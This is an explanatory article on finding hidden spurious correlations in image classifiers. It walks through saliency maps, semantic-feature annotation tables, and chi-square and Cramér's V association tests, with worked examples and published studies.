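# Detecting hidden spurious correlations in image classifiers with statistical association tests

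## Spurious correlations and what an auditor can compare

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "woman" or "man". It learns from training data, a collection of pictures that are already labelled. Suppose that in one collection every picture of a woman has a white date stamp and every picture of a man has a yellow one. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, made a collection like this from photographs of pedestrians so that they would know in advance what a classifier could learn from it. The colour of a date stamp is unrelated to gender, but a classifier that uses only the colour will still label the whole collection correctly, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

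The stamp's colour is a *cue*, a feature of the picture that a classifier may use to choose a label. An auditor is anyone who has to find out which cues a trained classifier uses. One way to look for cues is to record features that people can name for a sample of pictures, list them in a table beside the classifier's labels, and use standard statistical tests to see which features are associated with which labels. Interpreting a positive result is harder than running the tests, because "correlation" can refer to a fact about the pictures or about the classifier.

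### Why a good test score proves little

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of pictures held back from training that it labels correctly. Those pictures tend to come from the same source as the training pictures. If their stamps follow the same colour scheme, the program that reads only colours scores 100%.

The same thing happens by accident. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient during the X-ray, and hospitals differ slightly in where they put it. The classifier had learned to detect the token and used it to predict how common the disease was. New X-rays from the same three hospitals would show the same tokens,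 so a test on them would not reveal that the classifier relied on the token.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain why training allows a classifier to rely on a spurious cue. Standard training minimises the average loss, which measures how far the classifier's output for each picture is from the recorded label. The loss does not measure whether the classifier used the object or the cue to reach that output. If the cue is strongly associated with the label and easier to learn than the object, training favours the cue. Deep neural networks, the usual kind of image classifier, also lean toward simple patterns such as a background, even when the object would predict the label equally well.

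An average can hide complete failure on some of the pictures. Suppose a test set has 1,000 stamped pictures, in which 450 women have white stamps and 50 have yellow, while 450 men have yellow stamps and 50 have white. The program that uses only stamp colour gets 900 pictures right, or 90%. Ye and colleagues group pictures by both label and cue, then compare the average loss with the worst group's loss. Here the worst groups are the women with yellow stamps and the men with white ones, and the program gets every picture in both groups wrong.

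A classifier can reach higher accuracy on a skewed dataset, so an auditor can't tell from accuracy alone which classifier to worry about. Soilis (2020), in *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, trained the same type of network twice to tell women from men in pedestrian photographs. It reached 76.25% accuracy on the ordinary photographs and 90.46% on a selection in which the men faced the camera and the women had their backs to it.

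An auditor who already knows the cue can easily check whether a classifier relies on it. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a shortcut to the training images of several kinds of classifier, then tested each classifier on images with and without the shortcut. The difference between the two scores shows how much the classifier relies on the shortcut. They could make this comparison because they had added the shortcut themselves and knew what to leave out of the second test set.

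A spurious correlation is *hidden* when the auditor does not know beforehand which cue to look for. A drop in accuracy may reveal a problem, as when a bird classifier fails on waterbirds photographed over land. But *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that it is hard to identify the cue responsible unless someone has labelled it in each image. Often accuracy does not drop at all. Some methods work backwards from a classifier's mistakes, and *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) objects that these need counterexamples in the held-out images, which purpose-built benchmarks contain but ordinary datasets rarely do. According to Bell and Wang, researchers typically start to investigate only after a test set has exposed a failure. The literature also uses several terms, including "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching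 its questioner. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats this term, shortcut learning and simplicity bias as names for much the same problem.

### What makes a correlation spurious

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a work on text classifiers, give a formal condition that carries over to pictures. Let Y be the *true label*, the class recorded for an item in the dataset, and let A be some feature of the item. A class y and a feature value a are correlated in the training data if

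P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if learning the feature changes the probability of the class. In the original stamp collection, with equal numbers of women and men, the probability of "woman" is 0.5, and given a white stamp it is 1. In the version with exceptions it is 0.9.

The inequality alone doesn't separate spurious features from those that define the class. A dorsal fin raises the probability of "shark" just as blue water does, but a classifier should use the fin. A second condition therefore has to exclude defining features. Ravuru and Srivastava do this partly by frequency. They can set a ceiling on the share of a class that may have a feature, and drop any feature above it as defining. This rule is convenient for text, but it would fail on the stamps. Every picture of a woman has a white stamp, so any ceiling below 100% would discard the stamp as a defining feature. Someone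 who knows the subject has to decide, because frequency can't distinguish a defining feature from a spurious one that appears in every image of the class.

People find it hard to decide whether a visual attribute is core or spurious. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), which asked online workers to make this judgement, at first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The paper switched to asking whether the attribute is part of the object's definition, which made limbs core again. It also gives a more formal definition using a causal diagram, but describes even this as incomplete because it leaves out other confounding factors.

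In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *Discover and Cure* (2023) applies this definition to image classification, noting that a bed does not determine that a picture shows a cat, though the two go together if people mostly photograph cats in bedrooms. In practice, the paper uses a looser criterion and counts an attribute as spurious if it goes with the label in some environments but not in others. A correlation can be spurious by the first criterion but not by the second. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and a forecaster could use it.

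Bell and Wang's survey suggests that machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. Very few of the 65 papers in its first round did, and Bell and Wang sorted the notions that researchers use instead into four: a correlation may be objectionable because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm. The choice of notion hardly matters for a date stamp, but it matters for long hair in a collection of images of women and men. A person might well use hair length to guess, but a classifier that did the same would mislabel long-haired men and repeat a stereotype. The working definition of a *spurious correlation* here is therefore an association in the data between a class and a cue, where the cue does not define the class and the association may fail to hold elsewhere. A test can establish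 that the association exists in the data, but deciding whether it meets the other two conditions requires judgement about the task.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses "spurious" only for a correlated feature that a classifier has learned to use, and calls the feature harmful if it can make the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image, as when a bird feeder alone yields "hummingbird". This definition combines a property of the data with a property of the classifier. An auditor needs to distinguish the two, as Păduraru and colleagues do by using one term for correlations in a dataset and another for those that a classifier has learned.

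### Three quantities, and a fourth thing to find out

For each image, an auditor can record the feature, the true label and the *predicted label*, which is the class the trained classifier assigns. Comparing the feature with the true label describes the dataset and requires no classifier. Comparing the feature with the predicted label describes how the classifier behaves on that dataset. Neither comparison directly tests *reliance*. A classifier relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes its output.

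We can see how these differ on the collection of 1,000 pictures with exceptions by comparing the program that reads only stamp colours with a hypothetical one that ignores stamps and recognises every person correctly.

| | Colour reader | Person recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| White-stamped pictures with true label "woman" | 90% | 90% |
| White-stamped pictures with predicted label "woman" | 100% | 90% |
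| Test accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Effect of repainting a white stamp yellow | label changes | no effect |

The first row is the same for both programs because it concerns only the pictures. The second row shows a strong association between white stamps and "woman" even for the person recogniser, which never uses the stamp, because its labels are correct and the association is present in the dataset. The two programs differ by ten percentage points here, and the whole difference comes from the 100 pictures that break the colour scheme. Without these exceptions, as in the collection that Balayn and colleagues built, both programs label every white-stamped picture "woman" and every yellow-stamped one "man". Their tables of stamp colours and labels are then identical, so no statistic computed from them could distinguish the programs, and an auditor would need the last row to do so.

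Real classifiers differ in the same way. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that a language model trained on MNLI may or may not rely on that word. They edited candidate features out of the text while preserving its meaning, and confirmed that one model, BERT, relied on nine of ten features and another, RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. On a sentiment task they confirmed none. The correlations in a dataset are therefore ones a classifier might use, and which ones it does use depends on training.

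Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl, and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised the bird in all of them. When they prompted the image generator for firemen and a peafowl, the classifier recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". This is good evidence that firemen push the classifier toward "fire truck", but the new pictures may also differ from the originals in other ways, such as showing the bird smaller or half hidden. A strict test of reliance edits an existing picture and changes only the feature in question.

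To say that a classifier relies on a feature is to make a causal claim, and causal claims are hard to establish from a fixed dataset. Bell and Wang note that machine-learning researchers usually cannot intervene on the world behind their data. An auditor can at least intervene on the classifier's input. It is too late to change where the tokens were placed when the X-rays were taken, but anyone with the images and the classifier can move a token in an image and run the classifier again. The auditor first has to know that the token is the thing to move, and association tests help narrow that down.

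### From pictures to a ranked list

A *local explanation* accounts for a single prediction, and a *global explanation* describes how the classifier treats a whole class. The most common local explanation is the *saliency map*, a picture marking the pixels to which a prediction is estimated to be most sensitive. Saliency maps alone do not give a global explanation. Soilis notes that we learn nothing about the class from finding that pixel 200 was salient in one picture but not in the next, because a pixel's number, unlike a concept such as "hair", has no meaning across pictures.

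Balayn and colleagues distinguish two uses for a global explanation. In *validation*, the auditor tests a hypothesis, such as whether the classifier recognises ambulances by the red cross and flashing light or by the blue sky behind them. In *exploration*, the auditor has no hypothesis and looks for what the classifier uses. A hidden cue calls for exploration first, because the auditor does not yet have a hypothesis about it to test.

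TCAV, an earlier global method by Kim and colleagues, scores how much a concept such as "striped" matters for "zebra". The user must supply 50 to 150 example pictures of every concept, which is laborious and limits the test to concepts the user has thought of. ACE, another global method, by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds groups of similar image patches automatically, but the user must work out what each group has in common. Soilis wanted to answer questions that neither method handled well, such as whether a classifier associates men with the combination of a white bag and no long hair.

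His proposal was SEmantic Feature Analysis, or SEFA, a master's thesis that he defended at Delft University of Technology on 26 August 2020. In 2021 Balayn, Soilis and three colleagues presented a developed version at The Web Conference under the name SECA, for SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis. The two share a basic procedure:

1. The auditor draws a random sample of pictures and runs the classifier on them to obtain predicted labels.
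2. A saliency method marks the sensitive pixels in each picture.
3. People name what they see in the marked areas: an *element*, such as hair, and its *attributes*, such as black and short.
4. The auditor merges spelling variants and synonyms and builds a table with a row for each picture and a column for each *semantic feature*, meaning any element, attribute or combination of them that a person can name. A cell holds 1 if the annotators named the feature in that picture and 0 otherwise.
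5. A chi-square test picks out the features that are not independent of the predicted label, and a second statistic, Cramér's V, ranks them by the strength of the association.

The second step saves work, since nobody has to describe whole pictures, and it excludes much that is irrelevant to the classifier. It also changes what the auditor is comparing, because a 0 in the "hair" column can mean either that no hair was visible or that the saliency method did not mark it. The ranked list therefore covers features that people named in places to which the classifier seemed sensitive. This is stronger evidence of reliance than a correlation with the predicted label alone, but it does not establish that the classifier relies on those features. The SEFA table includes the predicted label but not the true one. An auditor has to add a column for the true label to check whether an association persists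 among pictures that share it. That check would distinguish the two programs in the example with exceptions.

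## Turning images into a table of semantic features

SEFA and SECA both reduce a photograph to a row of zeros and ones in a table, and an association test can only find a cue that has a column. To make the row for one pedestrian photograph in Soilis's thesis, the annotator described the man's short black hair, brown neck, and brown and grey shirt.

### The saliency map

Let x be the photograph, written as a list of pixel values, and let S_c(x) be the score that the classifier computes for class c, here "man". The basic saliency map is the derivative

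M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x,

which gives one number per pixel. The number is large where a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. As Soilis notes, maps of this kind mark where the classifier is sensitive without indicating whether the thing in that place counted for or against the class.

Plain derivatives produce speckled maps, because they can jump between two nearly identical pictures. SmoothGrad, a method that Smilkov and colleagues published in 2017, smooths out the speckle. It adds random noise to the picture n times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

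M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_i),

where each ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Fluctuations that depend on exact pixel values tend to cancel out, and areas where the sensitivity persists stay bright. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20% and saw no gain from using more than 50 copies. Soilis tried six settings of each on his own pictures and settled on 5% and ten copies, since further copies took longer and hardly changed the maps.

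Soilis chose a gradient method for two reasons. Earlier research had found that some saliency methods produce much the same map whether a network's parameters are learned or random, so their maps can't show what a particular classifier has learned. Plain gradients did not have this fault. He also planted simple marks in pictures of women, such as a square in the corner or a line along the top, and found that gradients located them more reliably than two other methods, LRP and LIME.

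### Boxes, words and synonyms

The annotator sees the photograph next to a copy with the saliency map overlaid as a half-transparent heatmap. The plain photograph is necessary because the heatmap can hide the real colour of a shirt, for example. The annotator draws a box around each bright area, names the element in one word, and lists its attributes. For the man above, the entries are "hair: black, short", "neck: brown" and "shirt: brown, grey". The form accepts a picture only when at least one box has both an element and its attributes filled in.

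Soilis used open text fields because he thought a menu would bias the annotators and lose information. A menu can only list attributes its designer has thought of, so it could miss hidden cues. He also did not show annotators the predicted label or the classifier's purpose, so that they would not look only for signs of gender. In a pilot with ten people and 20 pictures, some participants struggled to think of suitable attributes and asked for suggestions.

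The annotators in the main experiments were not blinded in this way. Soilis and the doctoral student who supervised him annotated the pictures themselves, one person per task, after agreeing which features to name and in how much detail. They knew what each classifier was for, and Soilis had planted some of the cues. Balayn and colleagues also annotated the pictures themselves for their main experiments. These results show what careful, informed annotators can record. A separate trial with paid outside annotators is better evidence of what an auditor could expect from people who do not know the cue. In both works, the researchers also tried automatic image segmentation but rejected it as too coarse, because the tools of the time labelled an ambulance "bus" and a pedestrian "person".

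With open text, one annotator may write "cap" where another writes "hat". If the two words get separate columns, each column has fewer 1s and the association is harder to detect. SEFA removes stray spaces and capitals, runs a spellchecker, and lets the auditor specify by hand which words mean the same thing.

SECA automates the last step with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups nearby words, and SECA then replaces each word with the one closest to the centre of its group. This correctly merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But it also grouped a lobster's antenna with terms for network equipment, because the embeddings don't reflect what is in the image. It also merged "hand", "fingers" and "thumb", which would hide the problem if a classifier responded to thumbs alone.

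When several people annotate the same picture, researchers have to decide which words to keep. Soilis suggests keeping a word only if at least half of the annotators used it. This removes careless entries, but it would also remove a small cue that only one person noticed. Balayn and colleagues use several annotators to collect a wider range of features, and exclude annotators who spend too little time on each picture.

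### Columns for different questions

Soilis prints the annotations for four pedestrians. Picture 1 is the man already described. Picture 2 has short dark brown hair, a brown ear and a white shirt; picture 3 has short black hair and a pale neck; and picture 4 has long black hair and a grey background. If we treat the class printed beside each picture as its predicted label, part of the table looks like this:

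| Picture | Predicted label | hair | brown | brown-neck | hair AND neck | NOT neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | man | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | woman | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Hair" is an *element* column. Element columns let an auditor check whether the classifier associates a kind of object with a class, such as bags with women. "Brown" is an *attribute* column, which records the colour wherever it occurs, such as on the neck and shirt in picture 1 and on the hair and ear in picture 2. "Brown-neck" is a *pair* column, which holds 1 only if the annotator labelled the neck as brown.

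Balayn and colleagues use a classifier that recognises ambulances to show why an auditor needs all three columns. With the "cross" column, the auditor can test whether crosses are associated with the label "ambulance", and with the "orange-cross" column, whether orange crosses are associated with it more strongly. With the "orange" column, the auditor can test whether the colour alone is enough, wherever it appears.

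Sometimes a pair of features is associated with a class even though neither feature is on its own. In one of Soilis's planted collections, half the women's pictures have a white date and half have a yellow date with a time. Half the men's pictures have a yellow date and half have a white date with a time. Yellow and an hour each appear in half the pictures of each class, so neither column separates women from men. But the pair "yellow-hour" occurs in half the women's pictures and in none of the men's.

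An AND column holds 1 when two features occur in the same picture. It is looser than a pair, since "yellow AND hour" would also hold 1 for a white time stamp on a picture of someone in a yellow coat. A NOT column reverses the zeros and ones of another column. Soilis planted a cue that requires both operators. Half the women's pictures carry a date alone, and the other half a date, a time and the name of a city. Half the men's pictures carry a date and a time, and the other half a date and a city. If the annotators name every stamp completely, the columns come out as follows:

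| Column | Share of women's pictures with a 1 | Share of men's pictures with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| hour | 50% | 50% |
| city | 50% | 50% |
| hour AND city | 50% | 0% |
| city AND NOT hour | 0% | 50% |

Logical operators make the table much wider. For the ordinary pedestrian pictures, Soilis's table had 1,265 feature columns without NOT and 3,932 with it. Many of the added columns, such as "NOT hair AND NOT road", were of little use. He advises adding NOT only when the absence of a feature matters to the question.

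When the auditor is exploring, SECA also limits the number of columns by testing the simple ones first, then building NOT columns and two-part AND columns only from the features that proved significant. This saves a lot of computation, but it could miss a cue like the city stamps, where "hour" and "city" are each unrelated to gender but informative together. To find such a cue, an auditor would have to build all the combinations or ask about the right one directly.

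### What a 1 means

A 1 in the "neck" column means that the saliency map marked an area and an annotator called it a neck. A picture can therefore have a 0 in that column even if a neck is visible. The NOT columns have the same ambiguity, so the 1 under "NOT neck" for picture 2 may mean only that the map did not mark the man's neck.

Under the narrower meaning, the table partly describes the classifier, because two classifiers with different saliency maps produce different tables from the same photographs. Suppose hair is visible in every photograph, but the maps mark it in exactly those that the classifier labels "woman". The "hair" column then matches the predicted label exactly. If the table recorded everything visible, that column would have a 1 in every row and show no association.

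But the same filter can make an auditor miss a cue. If the map doesn't highlight the cue, nobody describes it and it gets no column in the table. This happened with many of the date stamps on women's pictures in one of the collections with planted cues. The maps can also add features that are merely near a cue. In the collection with city names, annotators named a coat in 13% of the women's pictures and 2% of the men's, which Balayn and colleagues attribute to coats being next to the text.

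In the binary table, an area with low saliency counts as much as one with high saliency. Soilis therefore tried a numeric version, where each cell holds the average saliency inside the annotator's box, or 0 if there is no box. In an AND column, each cell holds the mean of the two features' values. Only the binary version has NOT columns.

The numeric version changed little for the pedestrians, giving the same top ten features in the same order. Their heatmaps were usually either bright or nearly blank, so brightness added little information beyond whether a feature was present. The two versions differed more on a task with ambulances and moving vans from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. These heatmaps were noisier, and only seven of the top ten features were the same in both versions.

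One feature that the numeric version dropped was the combination of a window and the side of a vehicle. Annotators recorded it in 61% of the ambulances and 31% of the vans, a clear difference in the binary table. Its average saliency over all pictures was 0.039 for ambulances and 0.027 for vans, too close for the numeric test to detect a difference. Among only the pictures that contain the feature, the average was about 0.064 for ambulances and 0.087 for vans. The combination was therefore rarer in vans but had higher saliency when it appeared, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall average.

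The numeric version also depends on how tightly people draw boxes, and a small box can reach a high average more easily than a large one. Soilis considered the numeric version promising for noisy heatmaps, but Balayn and colleagues used only zeros and ones in SECA and left weighted values to future work.

### How finely to name things

An annotator can label the same bright area "lobster" or "lobster claw", and what is beside it "background", "food" or "corn". Balayn and colleagues compared three levels of detail in these labels on a task with three ImageNet classes: American lobster, great white shark and tench, a freshwater fish that anglers usually hold up in the photographs. They had fine-tuned the classifier on these classes alone to make it more likely to use the backgrounds.

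At the coarsest level, all parts of the animal are labelled with its class name, and everything else is labelled "background". The features most strongly associated with the predicted labels at this level were "lobster", "tench" and "shark", with Cramér's V between 0.83 and 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1. "Background AND lobster" scored 0.89. An auditor would learn that the maps marked both the animals and their surroundings, but not which surroundings to examine.

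The middle level separates the parts of the animal and sorts the background into broad groups. "Lobster claw" scored 0.85, "blue water" 0.75 and "food" 0.46. The finest level names background objects such as rice and tomatoes individually, and showed that the face was the human body part most strongly associated with "tench". Balayn and colleagues consider the middle level sufficient for a general check, and recommend the finest for rebalancing the training images. The level of detail for colours did not change the interpretations.

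Naming features more finely also changes their ranking. At the middle level, the separate parts of the shark scored about 0.65 or less, below the 0.74 for background features. When Balayn and colleagues joined the shark's parts with OR, the score rose to 0.83. An auditor who read only the separate features might conclude that the water mattered more than the shark, when the difference came from dividing the shark into several columns. Balayn and colleagues recommend joining features with OR to get an overview whenever the annotations are very fine.

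### Crowd workers and trained annotators

Balayn and colleagues tested whether strangers could do the work by hiring people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task contained ten pictures with saliency maps, and three workers completed each task. They took 28 minutes on average. Most who finished in under 15 minutes gave only one or two simple annotations per picture, while slower workers averaged 2.8. Few workers covered all the salient areas, but their combined annotations provided the coverage needed.

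The crowd workers' annotations for the fish task revealed the main backgrounds that Balayn and colleagues expected: water for the shark, plates for the lobster, and grass, trees and human body parts for the tench. The researchers then compared the significant features from the crowd's annotations with those from their own. They measured precision, the share of the crowd's features that matched the researchers' features, and recall, the share of the researchers' features that the crowd also found.

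| Level of detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Middle | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Coarsest | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The researchers attribute the low scores at the finest level mainly to mismatched vocabulary. A program matched their list with the workers' list by word similarity, and it failed when the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce" but the workers had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". This lowers both scores, because the workers' word counts as wrong and the researchers' word counts as missing. Workers were also often more specific, distinguishing the shark's dorsal and caudal fins where the researchers had written only "fin".

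This explanation is plausible, but the rise in recall at coarser levels does not confirm it, because broader terms are easier to match whatever caused the mismatches. The examples are more convincing, although Balayn and colleagues do not give a score with the matches corrected by hand. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers, who may have missed things too. For an auditor, the genuine omissions are more worrying than the disputed words. Workers did not mention corn and lemon, probably because these were small and behind the main object, and a hidden cue may be just as easy to miss.

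### Cues that nobody suspects

SEFA and SECA both depend on saliency maps to point annotators to a cue they are not looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation can expose such a cue. Earlier studies had reported that explanations revealed spurious cues, but mostly ones the researchers already knew about or suspected.

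They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they tied one class to a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To test whether a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images that the classifier had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to the class. They called a classifier "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

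They then compared saliency maps using a structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An ideal map for a classifier that relies on the tag would mark only the tag. The results for SmoothGrad were as follows:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant classifier's map of a tagged picture, against the ideal map | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
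| Normal classifier's map of a tagged picture, against the same ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| The two classifiers' maps of an untagged picture, against each other | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The first row suggests that someone who knows about the tag and examines a picture containing it has a fair chance of seeing it marked. But a marked tag may not show that the classifier relies on it. In the second row, the maps resembled the ideal almost as closely when the classifier did not rely on the tag, especially for knees and dogs. All four saliency methods in the study performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

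The third row represents an auditor who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person to the problem. Their rule of thumb treats values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two classifiers' maps did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal version of the classifier to compare with. And a map of an untagged picture can't highlight the tag.

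The other two kinds of explanation also depended on someone already suspecting the spurious signal. When the researchers supplied the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV, which scores concepts from example pictures, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the spurious and normal classifiers did not differ significantly. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than saliency maps.

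The third kind of method ranks training pictures by influence, meaning how much the error on a test picture would change if a given training picture had more weight. When a classifier relied on a cue, more of the top-ranked pictures contained it, but someone first had to choose a test picture with that cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely", and the researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue were:

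| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 |

The explanations made people more cautious than predictions alone did, but people who weren't warned typically gave a neutral verdict. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty classifiers. The study tested explanation methods published between 2014 and 2018 on a small network and a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its results are evidence about the tools that SEFA and SECA used, but they may not hold for later methods.

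SEFA and SECA avoid part of the problem. Their annotators describe whatever the map marks, so "tag" can become a column even if nobody suspected hospital tags. The pictures are also a random sample from the dataset, so a common cue will appear in many of them, unlike the untagged pictures in the third comparison. A blurred background is still difficult to capture, because the map may not mark it and an annotator may not think to name it.

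The false alarms are a more serious problem for the table. If a normal classifier's map marks a tag that the classifier does not use, annotators will name the tag, and the "tag" column can then be associated with the predicted label, as white stamps were with "woman" for the person recogniser.

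## Measuring association with chi-square and Cramér's V

With the table of semantic features complete, an auditor tests each feature column against the column of predicted labels. The first step is a *contingency table*, which counts the images for each combination of feature and label. For the pedestrian photographs, Soilis reports that the attribute "short", which mostly described hair, appears in 9% of the women's images and 70% of the men's. He used 400 annotated images for these calculations. If we assume that the classifier labelled exactly half of them "woman", the counts are as follows, with expected counts in parentheses:

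| Predicted label | "short" recorded | "short" not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 18 (79) | 182 (121) | 200 |
| man | 140 (79) | 60 (121) | 200 |
| Total | 158 | 242 | 400 |

The *expected count* is the number of images we would expect in a cell if the feature and the label were independent. Under independence, the probability that an image has both "short" and the label "woman" is the product of the two separate probabilities, 158/400 and 200/400. Multiplying this by the 400 images gives

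E = (row total × column total) / N = (200 × 158) / 400 = 79.

The *chi-square statistic* combines the differences between the observed counts O and the expected counts E over all the cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling out, and dividing by E gives a difference more weight where the expected count is small. Here every observed count differs from its expected count by 61. The two cells for images with "short" contribute 61²/79, or about 47.1 each, and the other two contribute 61²/121, or about 30.8 each. The total is about 156.

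### Existence and strength

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a chi-square at least this large if the feature and the label were independent. In a table with two rows and two columns, a chi-square of 3.84 gives a p-value of 0.05, the cutoff that Soilis and Balayn et al. both use. A chi-square of 156 is so far above 3.84 that chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the women's and men's images.

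The p-value does not measure how strong the association is, because chi-square grows with the number of images. If the auditor annotated 4,000 images and found the same percentages, chi-square would be ten times as large. *Cramér's V* removes this effect:

V = √( χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1)) ),

where N is the number of images, r is the number of possible labels and c is the number of possible feature values. V is 0 when the observed counts equal the expected ones and 1 when the association is perfect. A feature in the binary table has only two values, so the minimum is always 1 and V is simply √(χ²/N). For "short" this gives √(156/400), or about 0.62. Soilis reports 0.61, and the rounding of his percentages is enough to explain the difference.

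Two invented samples show how the p-value and V can lead to different conclusions. Suppose annotators name a bag in three of ten images of women and seven of ten images of men. V is 0.40, but chi-square is only 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.07, so the sample is too small to rule out chance. Now suppose they annotate 20,000 images of each class and name a bag in 50% of the women's and 52% of the men's. Chi-square is 16 and the p-value is below 0.001, but V is only 0.02. The second association almost certainly exists, but it is very weak.

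SEFA and SECA need both chi-square and Cramér's V because a weak association can still be statistically significant. With 300 images and two classes, a feature passes the 0.05 cutoff if its V is above about 0.11. In a table with hundreds of columns, some features will pass by chance, so Soilis also discards features with a V of 0.2 or less as probable sampling noise.

The test assumes that the images are independent of each other. Soilis noticed that the pedestrian collection contains several photographs of some people, so a sample could count one man's haircut more than once and make the p-value too small. The p-value is also usually computed with an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are low. A common rule of thumb is that every cell should have an expected count of at least 5. "Red hair", which appears in 4% of the women's images and none of the men's, would have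 expected counts of 4 in its two cells in a balanced sample of 400. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the possible tables, is safer for features this rare.

### Why a rare cue can rank low

V depends on how exclusive a feature is to one class and how often it appears there. In the task with lobsters, sharks and tench, Soilis found a lobster claw in 80% of the lobster images and in no others, which gave a V of 0.85. A brown lobster claw was just as exclusive but appeared in only 21% of the lobster images, and its V was 0.39. A spotted claw appeared in 4% and had a V of 0.17.

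We can calculate this effect exactly. If there are k classes of equal size, and a feature appears in a share q of one class and never in the others, then

V = √( q(k − 1) / (k − q) ).

With three classes, a feature found in only one class has to appear in a third of that class's images to reach a V of 0.5. The feature "short" scored 0.61 even though it appeared in both classes, because it was much more common in one of them.

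Cramér's V measures how closely a feature follows the labels across the whole sample, so it can be low for a cue that completely determines the label in a few images. An auditor looking for a hidden cue may miss it for this reason. Suppose a hospital tag is visible in 4% of the X-rays that a classifier labels "pneumonia" and in none of those it labels "healthy", and that the classifier follows the tag every time it appears. If the two classes are the same size, V is only 0.14. The tag would rank far below "short", and a cutoff of 0.2 would remove it from the list.

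V also doesn't show which class a feature is associated with. In another sample of the pedestrian photographs, "long" had a V of 0.50 and "short" had 0.44, but the two features are associated with opposite classes. A feature and its NOT column always have the same V. V is more ambiguous with three classes. It would be about 0.58 if water appeared in 60% of the shark images, 60% of the tench images and no lobster images, but also if water appeared in 43% of the shark images and no others.

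An auditor therefore has to read the class frequencies alongside V. These frequencies also show which features are common in every class. Soilis's annotators recorded a tyre in 64% of the ambulances and 61% of the moving vans, and V was 0.02. The classifier may still be sensitive to tyres in both classes, since the saliency maps marked them, but tyres do not help distinguish the two predicted labels. Balayn and colleagues add a frequency analysis to SECA to find features relevant to several classes.

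### Numeric features

Chi-square requires categories, so it does not suit the saliency averages in the numeric version of SEFA. For a task with two classes, Soilis uses the *point-biserial correlation* instead:

r = √(n₀n₁/n) × (X̄₁ − X̄₀) / √( Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)² ).

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of images in the two classes, n is their total, X̄₀ and X̄₁ are the feature's mean values in those classes, and X̄ is its mean over all the images. The coefficient r lies between −1 and 1, and its sign shows which class the feature is associated with. For the pedestrians, r was −0.50 for "long" and 0.45 for "short", where negative values indicate an association with "woman". If the cells held only zeros and ones, r would equal V apart from the sign.

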